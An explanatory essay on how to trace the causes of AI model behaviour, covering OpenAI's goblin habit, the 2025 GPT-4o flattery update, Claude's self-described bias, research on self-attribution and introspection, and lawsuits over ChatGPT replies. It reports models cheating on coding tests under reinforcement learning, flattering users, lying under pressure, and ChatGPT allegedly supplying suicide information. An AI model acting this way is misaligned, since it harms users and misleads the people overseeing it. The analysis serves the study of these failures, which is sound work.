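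An independent experiment shows that a habit learned under one persona does not automatically spread to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary questions with answers that always mentioned a goblin. They varied the system prompt used in training, then tested each model under that prompt and others. When they trained under the opening sentence of the Nerdy instructions, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under other prompts. The habit spread much more when they trained under "You are a helpful assistant", with Qwen's goblin rate at 56.0 per cent under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under others.

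The order of training also made a difference. The next table gives averages over three system prompts.

| Goblin training | Tested under the trained system prompt | Tested under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the system prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then with it | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a model to mention goblins under a system prompt produced almost no mentions of them under other prompts. But in a model that already had the habit by default, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that all personas share a default persona, and that a habit spreads when training changes this shared part. ChatGPT's default personality already mentioned goblins occasionally, so the Nerdy reward might have strengthened a habit the personalities shared.

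The goblin models are only loosely comparable to ChatGPT, because they learned from example answers that all mentioned a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only made some replies score higher. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a separate experiment, where a model could earn full reward by cheating on coding tests. After training under a prompt about being an expert programmer, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of replies under that prompt and in 53.6 per cent under one that forbade cheating. Reinforcement learning can therefore spread a behaviour beyond the prompt used in training, although cheating on tests is very different from using a playful phrase.

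They also limited the spread in Qwen by penalising changes to the replies the model gave without a system prompt. This cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high.

### How the habit reached the next model

Developers often train a new model on replies written by an earlier one. OpenAI searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT‑5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This suggests a loop:

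Nerdy instructions → playful replies → higher reward for replies with creature words → more creature words → fine-tuning data → more creature words in the next model

The next model's replies can also become training data, so the loop can continue without the Nerdy instructions. GPT‑5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT‑5.4 did, even excluding Nerdy traffic. GPT‑5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, so Nerdy instructions at run time can't explain the increase. Comparing GPT‑5.5's own checkpoints could miss the effect of an earlier model's reinforcement learning, just as it could miss the effect of fine-tuning data from other companies' models.

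The search shows a possible route but does not measure how much it contributed. OpenAI reported "many" creature examples but no rate, and any large collection of answers will contain some goblins from fantasy stories. GPT‑5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the Nerdy reward itself may still have been in use. Methods that rank training examples by influence could estimate how much the creature examples mattered, and retraining without them would be a stronger test.

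OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models mention fewer goblins, the combined fix will have worked, but there will be no way to tell which change was necessary.

GPT‑5.5 needed a quicker remedy, so OpenAI told the model in its Codex instructions never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, who guessed from this line that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. Arena, a website where people compare models, had no such instruction and confirmed an increase in creature words in its own traffic, according to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*.

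The person who wrote that post also tried to reproduce the habit and mostly failed. GPT‑5.4 and GPT‑5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten replies each when asked what they would discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. Both answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten when asked for a creature beginning with G with no system prompt, but GPT‑5.4 answered "goblin" three times in ten when given the Codex instructions. The author took the scarcity of goblins as evidence that the habit was not a side effect of post-training, and leaned slightly towards explaining it as a state that coding personas bring out. But the habit was to use creatures as metaphors in explanations, which is different from naming a creature on request. Ten replies are also too few, since the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent when none of them mentions a goblin.

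### Why goblins?

A reward can only reinforce something the model already writes. OpenAI's account explains how a rare metaphor became common, but not why the model had begun to use it, or why a reward for nerdiness gave higher scores to goblins than to, say, jokes about physics.

The pretraining text is a likely origin of the creature words. A commenter in the Hacker News thread points out that engineers have long spoken of gremlins in the machine, and that such metaphors convey a lot in one word. If the habit comes from pretraining, base models should produce creature metaphors more often when continuing text by a playful programmer than text by an accountant. OpenAI could test this on the base model behind GPT‑5.1. A high rate would support the view that the habit began in pretraining and the reward amplified it, while a low rate would be a reason to examine the fine-tuning examples that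 came before the reward.

*The goblins are the paperclips* argues that OpenAI noticed this side effect only because it was a single noun that a simple search could find. A reward might equally change how often a model uses tools, or how it frames an ambiguous question. The article also claims that such side effects are probably much more common than the visible cases. This is plausible, but we can't estimate how many others there are from one visible case.

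### The flattery update of April 2025

Flattery can't be found by searching for a single word. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later wrote that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

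OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update was meant to improve the default personality and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second, fuller one, published on 2 May, to a good report on a service outage.

In OpenAI's later account, feedback is one cause among several. The update combined several changes, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that, once combined, each may have contributed to the flattery by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

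An invented example shows how this could happen. A frank reply to the ice-cube plan scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on a reward based on the thumbs-up button. A flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of main reward | Weight of thumbs-up reward | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of 20 per cent, training still favours the frank reply. Suppose a second new signal, which also favours pleasing answers and gives the two replies the same scores as the thumbs-up reward does, takes another 20 per cent. Either signal alone leaves the frank reply ahead, but together they put the flattering reply ahead. Testing each signal separately would therefore have missed the problem.

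There is independent evidence that people reward agreement. Wu and colleagues cite experiments with 2,405 participants in which validating advice made people less willing to repair a conflict, although they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. The thumbs-up reward could therefore plausibly have contributed to GPT‑4o's behaviour, but this evidence doesn't establish how much. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

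The evidence on memory is weaker still. OpenAI had seen cases in which a user's stored memories made flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. The effect of the stored text is easy to test, though, because OpenAI could run the same conversations with and without it and would not need to train a model.

### What restoring the old version can show

If flattery returns to its earlier level when a developer restores the old model, something in the update was necessary for the increase. The developer still doesn't know which part, because restoring the old model only compares having all the changes with having none.

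OpenAI had built some of the other combinations, because it tested candidate changes separately before combining them. But its launch process had no evaluation for flattery, so those tests couldn't provide the missing rates. If the company kept the candidate models, it could still measure flattery in each one, but it would need new training runs for the pairs of changes.

OpenAI also changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which complicates the comparison further. Saturday's replies came from the new weights with the old prompt, while Wednesday's came from the old weights, possibly with the edited prompt, so a drop in flattery between those days could combine the effects of both changes. OpenAI says the prompt edit was meant to mitigate much of the harm, but it published no flattery rates from before or after the edit. Even a large effect would show only that instructions could restrain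 the habit. xAI's deletion of prompt lines after Grok's antisemitic posts was better evidence of where the behaviour came from, because xAI had only recently added those lines.

The tests before launch had a more basic flaw. OpenAI's trial with a small group of users used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one measure, the same kind of data the update had used as a reward. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether its answers are better or just more flattering. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it.

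### What users noticed and what only OpenAI could check

In both cases, users gave the first warning or an important part of it. Complaints about overfamiliarity led OpenAI to count mentions of goblins, and the reaction to the GPT‑4o update helped show within days that something was wrong. User reports can reveal that a behaviour exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. For example, pants2's estimate that goblins appeared in more than half of conversations was based on one person's chats and didn't mention the selected personality. Wu and colleagues also note that public reports can't isolate training mechanisms.

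Only OpenAI could divide all of ChatGPT's traffic by personality, look up the reward scores for particular replies, track a habit through a training run or search GPT‑5.5's fine-tuning data. Outsiders can't check these results, and OpenAI chose which of them to publish. It gave enough numbers about goblins for readers to work out the 78-fold difference and notice that the growth rates don't match, but it gave no numbers about flattery.

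The goblins were also easier to trace because the reward applied to one optional personality, which left the others as a comparison group. The GPT‑4o update went to everyone within two days, and the small trial beforehand had not measured flattery. If OpenAI had kept a random tenth of users on the old version and graded both groups' replies for flattery, it could have properly estimated the whole update's effect. Giving other random groups versions that each lacked one change would have shown which changes were needed to produce that effect.

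## Asking the model why it did it

Few people can search reward scores or fine-tuning data as OpenAI did, but anyone can ask an assistant why it gave an answer. The reply is usually fluent and often apologetic, and people tend to share it as a confession.

In one such exchange in late 2026, John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat, asked Claude to summarise a report on media coverage of Gaza by Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. *Anthropic's Claude AI confesses it's been trained to protect Israel* (Cook, 2026) reports that Claude attacked Albanese's character instead. When Menadue pressed it, Claude said the cause was its training on Western media and US government framing. It called the bias structural and added that Anthropic operates in the same Western political and economic environment as the media Albanese criticised.

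### Why the confession is weak evidence

Claude's explanation may be correct, since a model trained mostly on Western text could easily pick up Western assumptions. But Claude has no record of which training documents changed its weights.

However, Claude has learned from a great deal of writing about language models, including many articles about their biases. The blogger ozsheri argues in *When AI “Confesses”* that a model admitting to bias is assembling language from such articles rather than revealing a hidden process.

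Claude's explanation also came from the conversation. Menadue had asked about a report on skewed Western coverage before he asked what had gone wrong, so that theory was already under discussion. Claude also told him that his deep knowledge of Palestine, Australian politics and health policy would let him catch such errors, which looks a lot like flattery.

Cook also thinks sycophancy produced the confession, and he denies that Claude can reflect on itself. Yet he cites what Claude "admits" to support his own view of its training data. If Claude would have agreed with Menadue whether or not the charge was true, its agreement is not evidence for either side.

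### The opposite accusation

A simple control is to make the opposite accusation and compare the replies. The researcher takes the conversation up to Claude's first summary, adds each of several follow-up questions separately, and collects 100 replies to each. The results here are invented.

| Follow-up question | Admits bias against Albanese | Admits bias in her favour | Admits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
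| Why is this so hostile to her? | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Why is this so soft on her? | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Why did you write it this way? | 20% | 5% | 75% |

With these results, an admission would mostly reflect the accusation. If the model instead admitted hostility but denied softness, its answers would depend on something in the summary. But any careful reader can see that a summary is hostile, so those answers would still not be evidence that the model knows where the hostility came from.

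Another control is to replace the summary with a balanced one written by an editor, then accuse the model of hostility anyway. Suppose 80 per cent of replies still admit it, compared with 85 per cent for the original. An admission should then raise a reader's estimate of the probability of bias from 50 per cent to only 85 / (85 + 80), or 52 per cent. A researcher can also give the transcript to another company's model and ask it to explain the summary. If that model also attributes the summary to Western training data, producing the explanation doesn't require any special access to Claude.

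The ChatGPT exchange that ozsheri discusses is suggestive. There the assistant admitted to "false symmetry", and ozsheri's series is about alleged anti-Zionist bias, roughly the reverse of Menadue's complaint. But the two cases involved different models and different questions, so they can't replace the controlled comparison.

Whether Claude's summaries are slanted at all is a separate question. To test this, *What Would Count as Proof?*, from the same series, recommends using matched prompts, repeated runs and several models. Cook reports that Claude told Menadue he would get the same response if he started again. Anyone could check this prediction by submitting the request 100 times in new conversations.

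People who ask a model why it did something may want to know any of these:

- what in the present context influenced the reply, such as a user's suggestion;
- what dispositions the model has, such as a tendency to give way under pressure;
- which training produced those dispositions.

The evidence that models can answer differs a lot between them.

### Reporting what influenced an answer

Influence from the context is the easiest to check, because a researcher can remove part of the context and run the model again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used this method to score what they call self-attribution. They asked models short factual questions, adding a suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". The researchers then removed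 the suggestion and collected four more answers.

1. If the model gave X with the suggestion and at most once in the four answers without it, the suggestion was influential.
2. If the model didn't give X with the suggestion, or gave it at least three times in four without it, the suggestion was not influential.
3. If the model gave X with the suggestion and twice in four without it, the researchers left the case out.

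An omission is a failure to name an influential suggestion, and a false attribution names one that made no difference. The overall score is

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, however rare influential suggestions are.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. When a suggestion had influenced them, nine of the models named it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71 per cent of the influential suggestions but also 65 per cent of those that had made no difference, so its statements were weak evidence of what had influenced it.

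Statements from a model that rarely names a suggestion can be more useful. Claude Opus 5.5 named 10 per cent of influential suggestions and 2 per cent of the others. When it names a suggestion, the odds that the suggestion mattered therefore rise about fivefold (10/2), so the admission is worth following up. When it writes "none", the odds are multiplied by 90/98, or 0.92, so the denial is almost worthless as evidence.

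Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method called CREDIT. They collect a model's replies, measure whether each suggestion influenced the reply, and rewrite only the last line to match the measurement. They then fine-tune the model on the corrected replies. The table shows the results on 105 test questions, each asked with a correct and a wrong suggestion.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, before → after | Omissions, before → after | False attributions, before → after |
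|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (Qwen) | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (Llama) | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

The gains are less impressive than they look, because a rule that needs no model does nearly as well. The rule names the suggestion as an influence whenever the answer matches it, and it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. The better test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where this rule scores 0.50. On this test, CREDIT raised Qwen3 8B from 0.49 to 0.77, Qwen3 14B from 0.68 to 0.82 and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model from 0.64 to 0.74, so these models did learn something about whether they would have given the answer anyway.

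Some of the remaining errors may come from noisy labels. A model that gives X half the time without the suggestion will, by chance, give X at most once in four answers 31 per cent of the time, and at least three times just as often. But human annotators questioned only 8 of 100 labels from cases scored as errors, so label noise probably explains a minority of the errors.

Training Qwen3 8B to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning raised its score there to 0.74, but users in this set-up don't see the reasoning, and the score for its final answer stayed at 0.50. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the model's accuracy in reporting the influence of a search tool from 0.72 to 0.53. The full method, which also used passages, tool results and another AI's answers, raised that accuracy to 0.84.

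CREDIT still helped little when the suggested answer appeared in a note in the system prompt, raising Qwen3 8B's score only from 0.62 to 0.63 and lowering Qwen3 14B's from 0.72 to 0.68. This suggests that asking a model may not reveal hidden persona instructions, although a note containing an answer differs from an instruction about tone. The method also needs an answer that can be matched, so a researcher applying it to praise for the ice-cube plan would have to compare rates of praise over many replies.

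Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models introspect. A model could learn that it tends to follow suggestions on obscure questions, and infer from the question alone that it probably did so this time.

### Reporting dispositions

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They measured twelve model configurations on nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. For sycophancy, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of many school and university subjects. They then asked the model to predict those rates, calculated how well its predictions correlated with the real rates, and ran several controls.

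| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same question about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

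Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of themselves. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general was to make the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer frontier models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

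The correlation measures whether a model can predict in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. A model that correctly reported giving way about 30 per cent of the time in every subject would score zero. On some evaluations, the models also behaved so similarly that there was little model-specific behaviour to predict. But self-reports did poorly even on two tests of following company policy, where most of the measurable variation was specific to each model. Predictions the models made after seeing the opening of each task correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22.

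Self-descriptions track a large change made by fine-tuning better. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models with emergent misalignment described themselves as more harmful, even without seeing examples of their own behaviour. After further training made them safer, their descriptions shifted back. The effect was clear in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code.

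The two findings are compatible, since a model may be able to report a broad change in its character but not how often it gives way on questions about law. The self-description may also just be part of the changed behaviour. A model trained to act like a villain will tend to talk like one, including about itself. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single activation direction, or an equally small change to the weights, could largely reproduce this kind of self-awareness. The paper suggests that the models may be adopting a self-aware persona in particular contexts.

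Narrow rules can be harder to report. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to avoid certain ingredients when describing dishes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 per cent, but the model's score for listing its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its other verbal reports were still more accurate than a probe of its activations, so the failure was specific to listing the rules on request. Someone who asked this model for its rules could have wrongly concluded that it had none.

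### Detecting a planted concept

Models may still have some access to their internal states. To test this, researchers add an activation direction for a concept, such as text in capitals, and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. They know the right answer because they planted the concept themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) counts a result as introspective awareness only if

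P(model reports a concept | concept planted) > P(model reports a concept | nothing planted)

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected a planted concept and named it correctly, but it warns that the rest of the model's account may be made up. A correct answer about one state therefore doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is correct. In one test of 500 concepts, 258 had a detection rate below 32 per cent.

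The wording of the question also matters in these experiments. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which normally denied that anything had been planted. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The document therefore helped the model report real information it had been failing to report, rather than just making it more willing to say yes. The accusation in the invented example has the opposite effect, and only trials with nothing planted can distinguish the two.

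Even then, the model failed to detect most of the planted concepts. A model can also detect a currently active concept much more easily than it can determine how often it flatters people, or why.

### Reporting which training was responsible

Claude's answer to Menadue was a claim about training. None of the experiments described here checks such claims against a known training history, so they provide no evidence that models can identify which training caused a habit.

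A model may have difficulty explaining why it behaved as it did. Tülu 3 could not have learned from any single training example that formal wording went with code, because the link lay in the composition of the whole dataset. In subliminal learning, the training data don't mention the preference the model acquires.

Models can sometimes recite text from their training, as Claude did with its "soul document", but that doesn't mean they can identify which of their habits the text caused.

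A proper test would give several copies of one model the same habit by different routes, such as example replies, a reward or documents about the character. Researchers would then ask each copy where the habit came from. Because the copies behave alike, none could work out the answer from its own behaviour. To pass, the copies would have to name the right route more often than an outside model that had read the same conversations, even when the questioner suggested a wrong one.

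### Using the answer as a hypothesis

A model's explanation is useful when it suggests a test. Suppose the ice-cube conversation and its system prompt contain 50 passages that might have encouraged the praise. Deleting each one in turn and collecting 200 replies each time would take 10,000 replies. If the assistant names two passages, the researcher can delete each separately and then both together, which takes 600 replies, plus 200 from the original text.

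If deleting a passage the assistant named reduces the praise, the deletion is the evidence, and the assistant's explanation has only saved time. If nothing changes, the researcher should test the other passages, because such explanations often leave things out. It is best to ask neutrally, in several new copies of the conversation, before anyone makes an accusation. The question should come after the reply under study so that it can't affect it.

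A model's statements about its dispositions can be used similarly. If a new version describes itself as more harmful than the last version did, that is a good reason to run behavioural tests on it, but a reassuring description doesn't justify skipping them.

Claude's explanation to Menadue is harder to test. Researchers would have to train models on different mixtures of news sources, give them the same post-training, and compare their summaries of the same reports. They could do this with small open models, but Anthropic would have to do it for Claude itself. Until it does, the explanation is a plausible guess that Claude could have made about almost any assistant.

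## What outsiders can establish, and how cause differs from blame

Menadue had only a transcript and the chance to ask Claude more questions. Other people can do more, depending on what they can rerun and change.

| Who | Tests they can run | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A user with a transcript | Send the same messages in new chats, reword them, try other products | The assistant can behave this way, and currently does so at about this rate for this account |
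| A company building on an API | Resample, cut and reword conversations; delete lines from its own system prompt; pair prompts with different models | The company's prompt, the user's words or the history changes the rate by so many points in this version of the model |
| A researcher with open weights | All of these on fixed weights; read and alter activations; compare with the base model if that is open too | A certain activation direction affects the behaviour, or post-training as a whole changed its rate |
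| A researcher with open weights, checkpoints and data | Compare training stages, rank training examples, retrain without a stage or dataset | Leaving out that stage or dataset makes the behaviour rarer in this model |
| The developer | All of these on the product itself, with its logs, reward scores and hidden prompts; randomised trials on users | The effect of each source, alone and in combination, on replies to real users |

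These conclusions depend on running the tests. OpenAI could have measured how each part of its April 2025 update affected flattery, but it published no such figures.

Open checkpoints and data let outsiders test the effects of training better than most can on a commercial product, but the results are about a different model. If preference training weakened refusals in Olmo, the same could have happened in ChatGPT, but only OpenAI can check. A developer with its own training records could also use the stage scores that Zhang and colleagues propose. Most of the calculation doesn't depend on the behaviour being studied, so the developer could do that part once and reuse it for every later complaint.

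Tests by outsiders are better at showing that something is enough to produce a behaviour than at ruling it out as a cause. If a company sends the ice-cube conversation through the API with no system prompt of its own and the model praises the plan in 60 per cent of replies, the app's persona instructions aren't needed for that rate of praise. If the model never praises the plan, the praise in the app could have depended on those instructions, a stored memory or a different version of the model.

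### Obstacles to testing a closed product

An outsider who tests a finished app doesn't know all the text the model receives. Even a published system prompt may be incomplete, as Grok's was in July 2025. Comparing the model's responses to two user messages is still valid if the hidden text is the same for both, but the app may insert different text for different users.

Memory creates a similar problem, because a new account has no stored memories and so can't reproduce what a long-term user saw. The best available test is to send the same messages many times from both accounts, but the accounts may also differ in other ways, such as the age the company has on record.

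Developers can also update a product without announcing it. Suppose a tester collects 200 replies to an excited user on Monday, 55 per cent of them flattering, and 200 replies to a calm user on Friday, 40 per cent of them flattering. The gap is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but an update on Wednesday could. Alternating between the excited and calm users on both days avoids this problem. Sending one fixed set of prompts every day would reveal the update, but not whether the developer had changed the weights, the system prompt or a setting.

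Some products have a router, software that chooses which of several models will answer. Suppose one model flatters in 10 per cent of replies and another in 50 per cent, whatever the user's mood. If the router sends 20 per cent of calm messages and 80 per cent of upset ones to the second model, calm users get flattery 18 per cent of the time and upset users 42 per cent. The user's mood raises the rate by 24 percentage points through the router, although neither model responds to mood.

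Sometimes the version that wrote the reply is no longer available. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, a day after the patient reportedly died. Outsiders can no longer repeat her conversations in the app as it was then.

Families and others are suing OpenAI over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by a ChatGPT user. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the company told the court that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service and not a fixed, tangible product. Whether or not that argument holds in law, a service that keeps changing is hard for outsiders to test.

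In the same case, the user's history contains more than 29,000 messages, which OpenAI has asked the court to keep sealed. Either side could pick striking excerpts to suit its argument. Grading every reply, or a random sample, would show how often the replies were harmful. But even a low rate could include a reply that did serious harm.

Courts can give outsiders more access. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of her alleged stalker, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. With only the logs, the lawyers have a transcript but not the model that produced the replies.

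### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn, under both strict product liability and negligence. Only the negligence claims require proof of carelessness.

The parents blame GPT-4o's human-like manner and tendency towards sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quotes their claim that their son's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they also allege that it built a relationship with him while drawing him away from people who could have supported him.

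In October 2025 the family added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before the death. Their lawyers say this changes the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct (Ostrovsky, 2025). According to the guidelines quoted in TIME, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in July 2022 to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 it instructed ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage self-harm.

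OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a filing quoted by Futurism, the company says the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also cites its terms, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and Adam's alleged statements to ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun at 11 and that people he had turned to for help had ignored him. OpenAI also says that the complaint quotes the chats selectively, but the full logs are under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (also reported in Carrier Management, 2025).

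No court appears to have decided which account is right. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* grouped the case with 11 others and put all 12 on hold until a judge was assigned to coordinate them. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Adam's father had opposed it. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December 2026, it was still unclear whether the company could be held legally responsible. Eight state attorneys general had also sued OpenAI that October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

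The two sides disagree about whether, and how much, the training and the messages contributed to ChatGPT's replies, and the replies to the death. Tests on the model can provide evidence only about what contributed to the replies.

| Claim | Causal question | Test that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Family: training and design produced the harmful replies | Would a model trained under the older guidelines have answered the same messages differently? | Resample the full logs at each turn, with the original version and with one trained under the older guidelines |
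| Family: ChatGPT built up a relationship over months | Did memory and earlier replies change later ones? | Rerun late messages without the stored memories, then without the earlier replies |
| OpenAI: the user misused the product | Would ChatGPT have given such replies without the prohibited requests? | Remove or reword those requests and generate new replies |
| OpenAI: the complaint quotes selectively | How typical are the quoted replies? | Grade all the conversations or a random sample |
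| OpenAI: he was at risk before he used ChatGPT | Would he have died without it? | No test on the model |

The family's claim about training and OpenAI's claim about misuse could both be correct. A model trained under the 2022 guidelines might have refused Adam's requests, and the model he used might have said nothing harmful without those requests. If so, removing either the change in training or the requests would have prevented the harmful replies. The breach of terms does not help explain what caused the replies, because the model would have responded to the same words in the same way if the terms had allowed them.

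The guidelines describe intended behaviour, so on their own they are weak evidence about the replies. A proper comparison needs a new training run, which only OpenAI could carry out. OpenAI began releasing the update known for its flattery on 24 April 2025, 13 days after the last image that the complaint describes Adam sending. That update therefore can't have affected his conversations, and evidence about it is of little help in judging the version he used.

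Nobody can rerun a person's life to test whether an assistant's replies caused a death. The same conversations may also have caused one outcome but not another. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a case in which a man killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The judge allowed separate suits over the two deaths to continue, partly because whether ChatGPT caused one death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused the other.

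Foreseeability concerns what OpenAI knew or should have known. According to Tech Policy Press, the Raine complaint alleges that the company's systems held months of conversations about suicide, but its moderation tool scored Adam's final image at 0 per cent for self-harm risk. If so, the tool may have scored the image without taking the conversation into account. OpenAI could run its detection tools on the logs as they stood on each date and count how many other accounts would have triggered the same warning. A warning that flags one account in 100,000 is much easier to act on than one that flags one in 50.

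### Degrees of responsibility

Even a complete list of causes would leave open how much responsibility each party bears. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a formal measure. An action is a cause if the outcome depends on it, either as things stand or after some other facts are changed. (They add conditions to exclude false causes.) Its degree of responsibility is

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

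where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so N is 0 and each voter's responsibility is 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

The same measure works for an invented case in which a user asks an assistant for a harmful reply and gets it. In one version, the developer could have trained the model to refuse, and the deployer (the company that offers the assistant to users) could have installed a filter. Either step would have stopped the reply, but neither company acted. In the other version, the developer trained the model to please users and the deployer told it to agree with them. Either one alone was enough to make it comply.

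| | User's request | Deployer's choice | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either safeguard would have stopped the reply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either fault was enough to produce the reply | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If either safeguard alone would have prevented the reply, any of the three parties could have prevented it by acting differently, so each has a responsibility of 1. These degrees of responsibility don't have to sum to 1, because they aren't shares. If either fault alone is enough to produce the reply, the reply is overdetermined, and a different choice by the deployer would prevent it only if the developer's choice also changed. Unlike Shapley values, the measure therefore distinguishes cases where both faults are necessary from cases where either is sufficient.

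Awkwardly, this measure makes a company less responsible when others make the same mistake. If ten faults are each enough to cause the behaviour, each has a degree of responsibility of only 1/10, although no company has behaved any better. People do seem to judge this way to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure predicted how people assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did. This doesn't necessarily make the measure a fair rule for assigning responsibility.

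Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility an agent should have expected before acting. In their example, a doctor who gives a patient a drug that proves fatal may bear full responsibility but no blame if he did not know of the danger. They add that in law, what he should have known may matter more than what he did know.

Suppose that before release the developer sees a 30 per cent chance that its training will be decisive for a harmful reply, a 20 per cent chance that the deployer's instructions will also be enough to cause one, and a 50 per cent chance of no harmful reply. Its degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.4. If ordinary testing would have raised the first figure to 80 per cent and reduced the last to zero, its blame based on what it should have known is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. A user who reasonably saw a 2 per cent chance of a harmful reply has a degree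 of blame of 0.02, despite a degree of responsibility of 1. A user can therefore trigger a harmful reply while the developer bears most of the blame.

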